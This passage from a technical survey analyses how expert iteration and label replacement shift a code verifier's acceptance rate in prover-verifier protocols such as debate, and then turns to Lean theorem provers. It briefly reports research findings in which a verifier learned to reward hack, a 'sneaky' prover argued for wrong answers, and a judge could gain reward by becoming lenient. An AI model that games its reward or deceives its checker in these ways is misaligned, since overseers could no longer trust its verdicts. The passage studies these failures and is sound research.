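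This training is simpler than the theory behind the protocols requires. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a valid proof system corresponds to an approximate equilibrium of the nip game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and both sides optimise for the worst case over all inputs. Expert iteration only makes success more likely on the programs it samples. In their conference slides, Hammond and Adam-Day write that there is "still much progress to be made on training algorithms". A good protocol may therefore do badly in these experiments because the training is poor.

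### Accuracy, precision and recall

After plain expert iteration, every protocol had modestly higher test accuracy than the solo verifier. The gains were largest for nip and mnip, at around 11%, though Hammond and Adam-Day do not say whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain.

Some of this advantage existed before training, since the untrained verifier was more accurate in nip than alone at all three levels of difficulty. In both settings its accuracy was lower on harder problems.

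Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts. The verifier rejected fewer correct programs in nip and mnip than in the other protocols, so its recall was higher. Debate and the solo verifier had high precision relative to their recall.

It is tempting to conclude that these two verifiers were cautious but trustworthy when they did accept. The ratio does not show this. Dividing precision by recall cancels the number of correct programs accepted:

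precision / recall = (number of correct programs) / (number of accepted programs)

Half of the programs in this dataset are correct, so the ratio equals 0.5 divided by the acceptance rate. A verifier that accepts one program in eight has a ratio of 4, regardless of how many of those programs are correct. The high ratios are therefore another sign of low acceptance rates, and a verifier that rejected programs at random would also have high ratios if it accepted equally few.

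A low acceptance rate can also hide how well a verifier can tell correct programs from buggy ones. As an invented example, suppose a verifier accepts 20% of correct programs and 5% of buggy ones, which gives an accuracy of 57.5%. Suppose also that it gives each program a noisy quality score and accepts those above some threshold. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct programs and one for buggy ones, these acceptance rates imply that the curves' centres lie about 0.8 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold to the midpoint would raise acceptance to about 66% of correct programs and 34% of buggy ones. Accuracy would rise to about 66%, although the scores would be unchanged.

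This complicates the comparison between protocols. A prover that argues for acceptance could improve the accuracy of a verifier that rejects too often just by making it accept more often, and the improvement of about 8 points in the example is close to the reported gains. The adp results are some evidence that this effect doesn't explain all of the gains, since adp's prover also argues for acceptance but nip and mnip gained more. But the prover can argue for acceptance over several messages in nip, and in only one in adp. A better control would be a prover that argues for acceptance without having seen the program. Hammond and Adam-Day used a control of this kind in a separate experiment on comparing graphs, and found that verifiers did better with the trained prover than with a random one.

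### A reluctance to accept

Even before training, the solo verifier tended to reject code, and extensive prompt tuning did not solve the problem. Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond this model and prompt. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that language models frequently judge correct programs to be defective or to fail their requirements. More complex prompts made these errors more frequent, especially prompts that asked for explanations and proposed corrections.

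*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for rejecting correct code. Some models treat efficiency as a strict requirement when the specification never mentions it, or object to rounding errors that do not matter. Others claim that a loop runs one step too many or too few when it is correct. In other rejections, models allege faulty logic in general terms, often without an example that anyone could check. A model that looks for subtle bugs could end up rejecting a correct program on grounds like these.

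The reward does little to correct the drift towards rejection, because a verifier could reject every program it is unsure about and do no worse on those programs than by guessing at random.

### What the filter does to the verdicts

Hammond and Adam-Day found that expert iteration lowered the acceptance rate both in debate and for the solo verifier, and they attribute both drops to the filter. A verifier that rarely accepts produces few correct acceptances, so its own training data contains few examples of acceptance.

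The invented verifier from above shows how this works. Suppose it judges 500 correct and 500 buggy programs once each, accepting 20% of the first group and 5% of the second:

| Programs | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 500 correct | 100 (kept) | 400 (discarded) |
| 500 buggy | 25 (discarded) | 475 (kept) |

The filtered set has 575 rollouts, of which 100 (about 17%) end in "accept", compared with 50% of the true labels. The share is low because the filter removes all 400 correct programs that the verifier rejected, which are the examples the verifier most needs to learn from.

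However, this does not yet explain why the acceptance rate would fall. The verifier accepted 12.5% of the programs (125 of 1,000), while 17% of the examples in its training data are acceptances. If fine-tuning only taught the verifier to match that proportion, its acceptance rate would rise in the next round.

This isn't a peculiarity of the chosen numbers. Let a be the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts and b the share of buggy programs that it accepts. With equal numbers of each, the acceptance rate is (a + b)/2, and the share of acceptances in the filtered set is a/(a + 1 − b). Subtracting the first from the second gives

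(a − b)(1 − a − b) / [2(a + 1 − b)]

The filtered set contains a larger share of acceptances than the verifier's own verdicts whenever the verifier does better than chance (a is larger than b) and accepts fewer than half of the programs (a + b is less than 1). If the verifier cannot tell good programs from bad, a equals b and the two shares are the same. The filter can preserve much of an existing imbalance, but it reduces the imbalance for any verifier that does better than chance.

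A verifier that could recognise the differences between the programs would do better still, because every verdict in the filtered set is correct. But a bug of a few characters is hard to spot. If the verifier can't learn what separates the 100 accepted programs from the 475 rejected ones, the easiest thing for it to learn is that "reject" is usually right.

### What could make acceptance fall

So something must make the verifier reject a larger share of programs than were rejected in its training data. The most likely cause is that it defaults to the more common verdict. Fine-tuning might teach it that a program should be accepted with probability 0.17, but a model that always gives its most probable answer would then reject every program.

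Sampling at a low temperature has a milder version of the same effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of one answer against the other. Suppose the verifier in the illustration learns to accept every program with the same probability, 100/575. Its odds of accepting are 100 to 475, or about 0.21. Squaring this gives about 0.044, so the verifier would accept only about 4% of programs in the next round. If it were then trained only on those new verdicts, acceptance would drop to about 0.2% in the following round. Pooling them with the first round's data, as the accumulated training set does, would slow the fall, but acceptance would still drop to about 1.6%.

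Overfitting could have a similar effect at any temperature if it makes the verifier too confident in its usual answer. Hammond and Adam-Day do not separate these possibilities, but one of their results fits the general idea. After training, the solo verifier tended to be either always right or always wrong over ten attempts at the same program. Its verdicts had evidently become more consistent, as one would expect if it had settled on the more likely one.

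Other projects have had trouble with unbalanced verdicts. *Critique to Verify* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a verifier for mathematics solutions, on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong. The verifier learned to reward hack, earning reward without doing the task properly. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed the problem.

This supports the idea that verifiers exploit an imbalance, but the incentive was different. When 75% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that calls everything wrong is right 75% of the time. In code validation, the same strategy is right only half of the time, and the imbalance appears only after the filter has removed the mistaken verdicts. The comparison therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that a filtered set with 17% acceptances would have the same effect.

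*SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains a model to check scientific answers, balances its data because a verifier may rely on how common each label is instead of reasoning about the answer. *CoVerRL* (2026) argues mathematically for using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. It shows that balanced training works like training on preferences, where a model learns to rate a good solution above a bad one.

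A simplified case shows why balance helps. Suppose a verifier gives every solution the same probability p of being correct. With one correct and one incorrect solution, its training objective is log p + log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, and it can do better only by treating the two solutions differently. With 100 acceptances and 475 rejections, the best constant answer is p = 0.17, which already favours rejection.

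Hammond and Adam-Day balanced their filtered set by label replacement, which recovers examples from the correct programs that the verifier had rejected. They could instead have discarded surplus rejections, but in the illustration that would leave 100 rollouts of each kind and throw away 375 correct verdicts. If the verifier had nearly stopped accepting, almost nothing would remain.

Another way to avoid the drift towards rejection is to have the verifier choose among several programs instead of judging one. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained code verifiers on lists of two to five programs for the same problem, exactly one of which passed all the tests. The verifier had to name that program. It cannot reject every program in this format, and random guessing is right only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a yes-or-no verdict. A verifier could still become biased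 towards, say, the first program, but a general bias against accepting code would no longer affect its answer. However, the format needs several candidate programs and a guarantee that one of them is right, so it would not suit someone who wants to know whether to trust a single program.

The same experiments tested what verifiers gain from learning from their wrong verdicts, which plain expert iteration discards. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and removed one ingredient of online reinforcement learning at a time. Learning from wrong verdicts as well as right ones improved the choice of the best program by a similar amount at every size, and was important for keeping the larger models' training stable. For small verifiers, fresh samples from the current model mattered most. These results suggest that discarding wrong verdicts can harm training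 even when a lopsided acceptance rate is not the problem.

### Why debate suffers

Among the protocols with provers, only debate led to very frequent rejection under plain expert iteration. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that this is because a prover arguing for rejection only has to show that one line contains a bug, while its opponent has to defend the whole program. The other protocols mostly avoid this problem because their provers do not face an opponent arguing for rejection in the same dialogue. In debate, the prover arguing for rejection also benefits from the verifier's existing tendency to reject.

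Two of the published debates show how little the rejecting side may need to win. In the first, from before training, the program had to choose numbers so that the average of certain medians fell within a given range, which was 3 to 5 in the case under discussion. The prover arguing for rejection listed ten medians for one possible output and presented them as evidence of a risk. The verifier rejected the program, even though the average of the prover's own figures is 4.4, which is within the range.

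In the second transcript, from after training, the prover arguing for rejection began by complaining that the code was inefficient. The verifier then asked the other prover, which was supposed to defend the program, whether any cases might still go wrong. It replied that the program might undercount in some situations, and the verifier again chose to reject. Two transcripts are too few to show how common this is, and either rejection may have been correct. But they show that the rejecting side can win with a bad argument, and that a question about possible flaws can lead the defending prover to give a damaging answer.

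Training the provers may widen the gap. In debate, each prover receives its reward when the verifier sides with it. If the verifier rejects 875 of 1,000 programs, as in the illustration, the prover arguing for rejection gains 875 successful rollouts to learn from and its opponent gains 125. The rejecting side could become more persuasive because it has seven times as much training data. This would lower the acceptance rate even if the verifier did not change. The solo verifier also drifts but has no provers, so this effect would have to be an additional cause.

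Hammond and Adam-Day call their account of the asymmetry a leading hypothesis, but they did not test it directly. One test would be to run debates on a task where acceptance is the easier side to argue, such as deciding whether a program fails on at least one input. A single failing input would justify "accept", so if the hypothesis is right, the verifier should drift towards accepting, or at least drift less towards rejection. Debate did better once label replacement had reduced the bias, which suggests that much of its poor performance came from the training and not from the debate format.

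## Stabilised expert iteration with true labels in place of verdicts

Hammond and Adam-Day use label replacement to counter the drift towards rejection. For part of each round's data, they keep every rollout, whether its verdict was right or wrong, and replace the verdict with the true label before fine-tuning.

### The algorithm

Each round of the stabilised version works as follows:

1. The current models produce rollouts on a tenth of the dataset, as before.
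2. The training code divides the rollouts into a filtered part and a relabelled part.
3. From the filtered part, the verifier's training data gains only the rollouts in which the verdict matched the label.
4. From the relabelled part, it gains every rollout, with the true label in place of the verdict. A verdict that was already right stays the same.
5. The verifier is fine-tuned from the original model on this data and the data from earlier rounds.
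6. The provers train as in the plain version, on the rollouts that earned them a reward.

The relabelled share of the rollouts shrinks linearly from 80% to 0%. If the first of the eight rounds uses 80% and the last uses 0%, the rounds in between use about 69%, 57%, 46%, 34%, 23% and 11%.

### What the verifier trains on

The earlier hypothetical verifier shows how this changes the training data. It accepts 20% of 500 correct programs and 5% of 500 buggy ones. With 80% replacement, 800 rollouts receive their true labels, giving 400 acceptances and 400 rejections. The other 200 go through the filter, which keeps 20 acceptances of correct programs and 95 rejections of buggy ones. The training set then has 915 examples, of which 420 are acceptances.

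| Relabelled share | Acceptances | Rejections | Total | Acceptances as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 420 | 495 | 915 | 46% |
| 40% | 260 | 485 | 745 | 35% |
| 0% | 100 | 475 | 575 | 17% |

In general, if s is the relabelled share, and the verifier accepts a share a of correct programs and a share b of buggy ones, acceptances make up

[s + (1 − s)a] / [2s + (1 − s)(1 + a − b)]

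of the training set, assuming equal numbers of correct and buggy programs in both parts.

At 80% replacement, 340 of the 800 relabelled verdicts change, because the other 460 were already right. Of those changes, 320 turn "reject" into "accept" and 20 do the reverse. The rule applies equally to both verdicts, but it mostly adds acceptances here because this verifier's errors are mostly wrong rejections.

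The changed verdicts also affect the model more than the confirmed ones do. When a model trains on a yes-or-no answer to which it already gives probability p, the initial push on its log-odds is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the original model accepts every correct program with probability 0.2 and every buggy one with probability 0.05. A new "accept" on a correct program then pushes the model sixteen times as hard as a confirmed "reject" on a buggy one (1 − p is 0.8 for the first and 0.05 for the second). Zelikman and colleagues similarly say that the answers that pass the filter in their own loop tend to be the ones the model is most confident about, and so provide a weaker training signal.

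Replacement also reduces the danger that the verifier defaults to the more common answer. In the earlier example, a verifier that had learned only the proportion of acceptances, and sampled its verdicts at a temperature of 0.5, would accept about 4% of programs in the next round. With 46% acceptances in its training data, it would accept about 42%. But a verifier that could not tell the programs apart and always gave its most probable answer would still reject everything, because 46% is less than half.

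### Why the share shrinks

Hammond and Adam-Day do not explain why they reduce the share over time, but a plausible reason is that replacement is most useful while the verifier rejects too much. The filter does not harm a verifier whose errors are balanced. For example, if the verifier came to accept 66% of correct programs and 34% of buggy ones, the filter would keep 330 acceptances and 330 rejections without any replacement. By that stage, the verifier's own correct rollouts may also be better training examples than relabelled ones, because their verdicts are more likely to follow from the dialogue.

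But once the share reaches zero, the filter again discards every correct program that the verifier rejects, so the drift could return. If the verifier that cannot tell correct programs from incorrect ones trained only on its newest filtered verdicts and kept sampling at a temperature of 0.5, its acceptance rate would fall from 42% to 34%, then 21%, then 7%.

The actual schedule leaves little time for this to happen, because replacement stops only at the end. The accumulated data would also slow the fall. If the invented verifier behaved the same way in all eight rounds, the pooled training set would have the same proportions as the 40% row of the table, because the average relabelled share is 40%. Acceptances would make up 35% of the final training set, but only 17% of the data added in the last round.

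The experiment therefore does not test whether a verifier stays balanced once replacement ends. One could test this by training only on the new data for several more rounds, with no replacement.

### Effects on acceptance and accuracy

Hammond and Adam-Day found that label replacement greatly reduced the mode collapse seen in plain expert iteration. It also gave the solo verifier a much higher mean accuracy. In the protocols with provers, mean accuracy changed little, rising in some, including debate, and falling in others. Worst-case performance improved in every protocol.

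The solo verifier gained a lot from label replacement and the protocols changed little, so the protocols' lead over it must have narrowed. Some of the apparent benefit of talking to a prover therefore came from training the baseline badly. We would expect this if a prover that argues for acceptance helps partly by making a verifier that tends to reject accept more often.

The solo verifier might have improved by accepting more programs at the same level of skill, or by getting better at spotting bugs. In the earlier example with bell curves, moving the threshold alone gave acceptance rates of 66% for correct programs and 34% for buggy ones. If those rates were 75% and 25%, the verifier would have become better at telling the programs apart, because the distance between the centres of the curves would have grown from 0.8 to about 1.35 standard deviations. Hammond and Adam-Day do not separate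 the two effects. The difference matters in practice because one can move the threshold without fine-tuning if the model gives a usable probability for "accept".

In debate, replacement can also change what the provers learn. They train on the verifier's actual verdicts, not the overwritten ones, so replacement affects them only once it changes the verifier's behaviour. If the verifier accepted 42% of 1,000 programs instead of 12.5%, the prover arguing for acceptance would have 420 successful rollouts to learn from instead of 125, and its opponent would have 580 instead of 875. Some of debate's improvement may therefore come from a more even contest between the provers.

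### How close this is to supervised fine-tuning

Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the solo verifier gains so much because the new scheme is closer to standard supervised fine-tuning, where a model trains on inputs paired with their true labels. The similarity may be even greater for the solo verifier than this implies. They prompt the nip verifier to write only its decision in its last message, and the published adp and mac transcripts also end in a bare "accept" or "reject". If the solo verifier answers this way, each of its training examples is a specification, a program and a one-word verdict. Any verdict that passes the filter matches the true label.

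Plain expert iteration would then amount to supervised fine-tuning on only the programs that the verifier already judges correctly. Label replacement adds programs that it misjudges. With 100% replacement in every round, the verifier's samples would not affect its training, and the method would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The solo verifier's gain is therefore more likely to come from the labels on programs it had misjudged, which the stabilised version adds, than from expert iteration. If the invented verifier did not change over eight rounds of 1,000 rollouts, plain expert iteration would use 4,600 of the 8,000 labels, the stabilised version 5,960 and supervised fine-tuning all 8,000. Supervised fine-tuning on all the labels might have done better still, without any rounds of sampling.

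The loop is more useful when the model writes out its reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues compared the two approaches on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it to answer directly, on all the training questions, gave 60.0% accuracy. Training it on its own reasoning that had reached correct answers gave 68.8%, even though this used only about 70% of the questions. A code verifier that explained its verdicts might similarly learn something from expert iteration that it could not learn from supervised fine-tuning on bare labels, since the labels contain no reasoning.

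The protocols with provers are an intermediate case. The verdict is still a label, but the dialogue before it depends on the current provers, so fresh rollouts expose the verifier to their latest arguments. The verifier can be trained on these arguments without filtering its verdicts. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a related game in which one model faithfully rewrites a solution to make it easier to check, while a "sneaky" model writes a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The verifier scores each argument between 0 and 1, and a standard classification loss compares the score with the truth. The loss includes every example, even those that fooled the verifier, so no filter can unbalance the data.

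### The cost of overwriting a verdict

Label replacement costs nothing extra in labels, because plain expert iteration already needs them to check every verdict.

The same approach is much less useful when the model writes programs. Unit tests can show that a program fails, but they cannot supply a working replacement. An experimenter could substitute a human solution, but Singh and colleagues found that models learned less from human solutions than from their own.

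A more serious problem is that a new verdict may contradict the dialogue before it. In the invented example, 320 of the 420 acceptances in the first round come from rollouts that originally ended in "reject". In the published debate, the prover defending a program admitted that the program might undercount. If that program was correct and the rollout fell into the relabelled part, the verifier would learn to accept after such an admission. This could teach it to ignore the provers and judge the code alone.

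The contradiction is sometimes useful. Plain expert iteration discards the dialogues in which the nip prover convinces the verifier that a buggy program is correct, whereas the relabelled part keeps them with "reject" at the end. The verifier then trains on the arguments that fooled it, and can learn that a reassuring answer doesn't prove that the code works.

Replacing verdicts with true labels also removes the pressure to ask better questions. Useful questions should be somewhat more common in filtered dialogues than in all rollouts, but the relabelled part keeps every dialogue, however poor its questions. If fine-tuning trains the verifier on its questions as well as its verdicts, the bad questions count as much as the good ones. This may be one reason the solo verifier, which asks no questions, gained more than the verifiers that talk to provers. Hammond and Adam-Day do not test this,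 but a simple test would be to train only on the verdict in relabelled rollouts and on the whole dialogue in filtered ones.

### Showing the model the answer first

Zelikman and colleagues had already found another way to learn from failed attempts, which they call rationalisation. Instead of changing the answer at the end of a failed attempt, it has the model write new reasoning that leads to the right answer:

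1. The model tries a question and gets it wrong.
2. It sees the question again, this time with the correct answer marked, and writes an explanation followed by an answer.
3. If the answer is now correct, the explanation and answer go into the training data.
4. The training example leaves out the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.

One of their questions asks where people put grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to explain why items someone is about to buy go in a cart.

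The benefit varied between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, rationalisation raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, and the share of training questions used rose from about 70% to 87%. On addition problems, one round of fine-tuning raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and the model could learn sums of several lengths at once instead of one at a time. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Explanations written with the hint covered just 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions, so seeing the final number evidently did little to help the model find the steps.

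The model may invent reasoning to fit the answer. Singh and colleagues tried rationalisation in preliminary experiments and found a substantial increase in solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. They did not use it in ReST-EM.

Code validation would probably make this problem worse. A verifier told that a program is buggy can write "reject" after any complaint, and a checker given only the verdict cannot tell whether the bug is real. Overwriting a bare verdict avoids this risk because the verifier has written no explanation that could be false. The mismatch between dialogue and verdict may be confusing, but the verifier does not learn to make up evidence.

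A stricter check could make explanations safer to train on. *OPV* (2025) uses expert iteration to train a verifier to find the first wrong step in a long solution. It keeps a rollout only if this step matches the one marked by human experts, which is much harder to guess than a yes-or-no verdict. It also adds successful attempts from other strong models, which can supply examples that the verifier fails to produce. Something similar might work for code validation. The bugs there come from edits to correct programs, so the position of each edit is known, and a checker could require the verifier to point to it.

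### Balance without replacement

Label replacement evens out the numbers of the two verdicts, adds programs that the verifier got wrong and enlarges the training set. In the invented example, the first round's training set grows by 59%, from 575 examples to 915. Any of these three changes could improve accuracy. The table below shows how other ways of building the training set would separate their effects, starting from the same 500 correct and 500 buggy programs.

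| Training set | Acceptances | Rejections | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filter | 100 | 475 | 575 |
| Discard surplus rejections | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Repeat acceptances until the verdicts balance | 475 | 475 | 575 |
| Ten attempts per program, keeping one correct verdict | 446 | 500 | 946 |
| Replace 80% of verdicts | 420 | 495 | 915 |
| Replace all verdicts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

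Hammond and Adam-Day report results only for the plain filter and the annealed version of label replacement. Repeating the acceptances would be the most informative addition, because it balances the verdicts without adding any programs. If it worked as well as label replacement, balance would explain the gain. If accuracy stayed low, the gain would more likely come from the programs that the verifier had misjudged. Replacing every verdict in every round would show whether the filtered part contributes anything, and keeping the share constant at 40% would show whether the annealing matters.

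Balance alone would probably help. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes judge models for a recommendation system that became biased towards the most common class in their training data. The remedy was to add examples of the rarer classes from earlier rounds of human annotation. In *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025), about 56% of the training records had a score of 4 on a five-point scale. This made the judge favour particular scores, and balancing the records reduced the bias. A verifier trained on accurate labels can therefore still favour one answer. Label replacement balances the training set here partly because exactly half the programs are correct. If only 10% were correct, replacing every verdict would make 90% of the training set rejections.

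The row with ten attempts per program follows a method from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), which trains a model to choose the better of two responses. The model judges each pair several times, and one of the judgments that match the label, chosen at random, goes into the training set. If none match, the pair is left out. In code validation, a correct program with a 20% chance of acceptance on each attempt has an 89% chance of being accepted at least once in ten attempts, so 500 such programs would add about 446 acceptances to the training set, one per program.

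That calculation assumes that every correct program has the same chance of being accepted. If the verifier always accepts 100 of them and always rejects the other 400, ten attempts per program get no more programs accepted than one. This is a concern for the solo verifier, whose verdicts on a given program became very consistent during training. Label replacement works in either case because it doesn't depend on the verifier ever producing the right verdict.

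Online reinforcement learning can balance the data without overwriting verdicts, since it can also learn from wrong ones. *CoVerRL*, the balanced-training method mentioned earlier, has no true labels, so it treats a model's most common answer to a mathematics problem as correct and its least common answer as wrong. Even with these unreliable labels, the verifier's accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55.8% to 81.2% for a smaller Qwen model. These gains came from the whole method, so they do not measure the effect of balance alone.

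Another option is to control the acceptance rate directly. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) addresses the opposite drift, towards leniency, in a model that writes responses and then judges whether they meet a checklist. The judgments determine the model's reward, so it can increase that reward by becoming lenient. Training on examples with known labels helps keep the judgments accurate but does not fully remove this incentive, so the method adds a penalty for answering "yes" too often on items that fail. A code verifier could have a similar penalty for rejecting too many correct programs. This also suggests that true labels may not be enough when another part of training keeps rewarding the biased answer, as the provers might in debate.

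As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a later use or replication of stabilised expert iteration. Later papers that cite the work mostly draw on its theory and protocols. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites it for the link between equilibria and valid proof systems. *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls it the closest conceptual comparison to its own method, but does not train its models further, so it cannot test the scheme. Hammond and Adam-Day list new training algorithms among their next steps. The evidence for replacing verdicts with true labels therefore still comes from one dataset and one verifier model, GPT-4o-mini.

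## Many rounds of expert iteration in theorem proving

Formal theorem proving avoids much of the trouble that lucky guesses cause in code validation. A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. Lean, the proof assistant behind all the systems below, accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a model can hardly pass by accident. This has let researchers run expert iteration for many more rounds than the two or three of ReST-EM. (A "prover" here is a model that writes proofs, unlike the provers that argue with a verifier in Hammond and Adam-Day's protocols.)

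### What Lean can and cannot check

The claim that 12 divides 4^(n+1) + 20 for every natural number n can be proved in Lean by induction. A Lean proof consists mostly of tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on n" or "simplify this expression". After each tactic, Lean either shows what remains to be proved or reports an error. Induction works because the first number is 24, each later number is four times the previous one minus 60, and 12 divides both 24 and 60.

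A unit test would check this claim for a few values of n, whereas the proof covers all of them. Lean can also check proofs without an answer key, so adding training problems only requires more statements. A language model can produce these by translating ordinary mathematics problems into Lean.

However, Lean cannot check whether a translation means the same as the original problem. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, but withdrew one after its Lean statement turned out to be wrong. For the training data, a language model judged four times whether each translation was faithful, and translations it approved fewer than twice were dropped. A model can still learn valid proof steps from a mistranslated statement, but mistranslations make the number of solved problems less meaningful.

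### Goedel-Prover and its growing set of proofs

Goedel-Prover writes a whole proof at once, with no feedback from Lean along the way. By the end, its training statements numbered 1.78 million. About 1.64 million were translations of competition and school problems, and 140,000 came from an existing collection called Lean Workbook. Each round works as follows:

1. The current prover writes 16 proofs for every statement.
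2. Lean checks them.
3. For each statement with at least one correct proof, one of the correct proofs, chosen at random, goes into the training data.
4. Fine-tuning starts again from the same base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, and uses the proofs from all rounds so far.

A stronger existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, wrote the first proofs. Step 1 produces about 28 million attempts when run on all 1.78 million statements. Writing them took 6 hours on 64 graphics processors, and checking them took 10 hours on 8,000 ordinary processors. One pass of fine-tuning took 12 hours on only four graphics processors.

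Keeping one proof per statement corrects the bias towards easy problems more thoroughly than ReST-EM's cap of ten. Every solved statement has the same weight, as in the exact M-step, and a randomly chosen correct proof is a single draw from the E-step distribution q. Lin and colleagues do not test other caps.

Accumulation keeps in the training set proofs that the prover found partly by luck. If the prover solves a statement with probability 0.05 per attempt, 16 attempts will contain a correct proof only 56% of the time. A loop that trained only on the newest proofs would have no proof of this statement in almost half of its rounds. Again, there is no comparison run without accumulation, and none that continues from the previous round's model instead of restarting.

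The training data grew as follows:

| Round | Translated statements | Of these, solved | Solved in Lean Workbook (of 140,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,600 |
| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 | 20,600 |
| 2 | 270,000 | 128,700 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 24,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 25,400 |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 27,800 |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 28,800 |
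| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 29,700 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 30,300 |

About 90% of the solved translations came in the four rounds that added new statements (1, 2, 4 and 7). Growth slowed quickly when the pool of statements stayed the same, and rounds 5 and 6 added only 2.5% and 1.5% to the number solved. The effect of the rounds themselves is clearer on Lean Workbook, whose size never changed. The number of solved statements there rose by roughly 1,000 per round.

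But a cumulative count of solved statements cannot fall, and it would rise even if the prover never improved. A model that solves a statement with probability 0.005 per attempt has an 8% chance of solving it in one round of 16 attempts and a 47% chance over eight rounds. To measure the benefit of training, one would have to compare the results with those of the original prover given the same number of attempts.

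### Where training and test progress part

Scores on new problems are better evidence that the prover improved. miniF2F has 244 test problems from school mathematics and competitions, ProofNet consists of exercises from undergraduate textbooks, and NuminaTest contains 250 held-out problems from Goedel-Prover's own pool of translations. Lin and colleagues describe a relatively consistent improvement across rounds, and give these exact scores, in per cent, for two of them:

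| Prover | miniF2F | ProofNet | NuminaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0 | 16.0 | 53.6 |
| Round 6 | 56.6 | 13.3 | 59.2 |
| Round 6, with Mathlib proofs | 54.1 | 15.6 | 58.8 |
| Round 8, with Mathlib proofs | 57.6 | 15.2 | 61.2 |

The round 6 prover had many more solved statements to learn from, yet it did worse on ProofNet than the model that had written the first proofs. Its ProofNet score correlated only weakly with its scores on the other sets. ProofNet depends on abstract definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whereas competition problems mostly use basic facts about numbers and geometry. Adding 104,000 items from Mathlib to the training data recovered most of the drop on ProofNet but lowered the miniF2F score by 2.5 points, or about six problems.

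This looks different from the overfitting on APPS, since results kept improving on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The prover had specialised in competition mathematics. More rounds on the same kind of problem would probably not fix that, and the Mathlib comparison shows that the choice of training data can shift the specialisation in either direction.

Between rounds 6 and 8, the team nearly doubled the pool by adding translations from a second model with a different style. Style can matter a lot on a single problem. On one problem about an even function, the prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts when the statement gave the condition directly, and in none when it first defined a term for "even". On another, the prover failed every time with the second model's version but succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts with the first model's.

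An ablation at round 8 trained the prover on translations from one model at a time. The prover scored 56.5% and 56.2% on miniF2F, compared with 57.6% when trained on both sets together. The combined set was also larger, so the improvement could have come from more varied styles, more data, or both.

Goedel-Prover shows little sign of losing variety in its proofs. It beat DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on miniF2F by 7.6 points with 32 attempts per problem, 7.8 with 3,200 and 6.2 with 25,600. If it had been producing only a few kinds of proof, its lead would have shrunk more as the attempts increased. When Lin and colleagues trained it further with DPO or GRPO, its score with 32 attempts rose above 60%, but extra attempts then helped less.

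*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) found a similar contrast by forcing provers to begin their proofs in 15 different ways. This helped DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which had gained nothing from raising its attempts from 32 to 64, but it made Goedel-Prover solve about ten fewer theorems. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's model solved 17% of the miniF2F problems (42 of 244) in this set-up, compared with its usual 50%.

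### Discarding steps that are too easy or too strange

BFS-Prover-V2, a ByteDance system, proposes one tactic at a time and receives Lean's response before proposing the next. It combines the model with a tree search that tries several tactics from each position and extends the most promising partial proofs first. As in the original expert iteration on Hex, the model trains on what the search finds. Each training example pairs a position in the proof with the tactic that led onwards from it. Each round runs about 10 million searches over a corpus of about 3 million statements.

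In their BFS-Prover-V2 paper, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) warn that training on every successful tactic "quickly leads to diminishing returns, performance stagnation, and mode collapse". By mode collapse they mean that the prover relies on a narrow range of tactics. This is closer to the loss of variety in Yuan and colleagues' large model than to a verifier that always rejects.

They do not report a run in which this happens. Instead, they cite earlier work, including the first version of their own system, which Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) presented in *BFS-Prover* as robust against mode collapse. Over several rounds, that version's proofs grew from an average of 10.2 tactics to 16.7, and its tactics kept a wide range of lengths. This doesn't contradict the warning, because the first version already left out theorems that it could prove with its most confident tactics. Length is also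 a crude measure of variety, since tactics of many lengths could all use the same idea.

The second version filters individual steps instead of whole theorems. For each successful tactic, it looks at the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. (Xin and colleagues call this perplexity.) A tactic with probability 0.98 scores about 0.02, and one with probability 0.001 scores about 6.9. The scores in a round roughly follow a bell curve, and the filter removes both ends:

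- The low end contains obvious steps, such as basic simplification. Xin and colleagues argue that these teach the model nothing new and encourage overfitting.
- The high end contains steps that the model found very surprising. In their case studies, these were often needlessly complicated, such as a powerful tactic with many unnecessary settings where a simple one would do.

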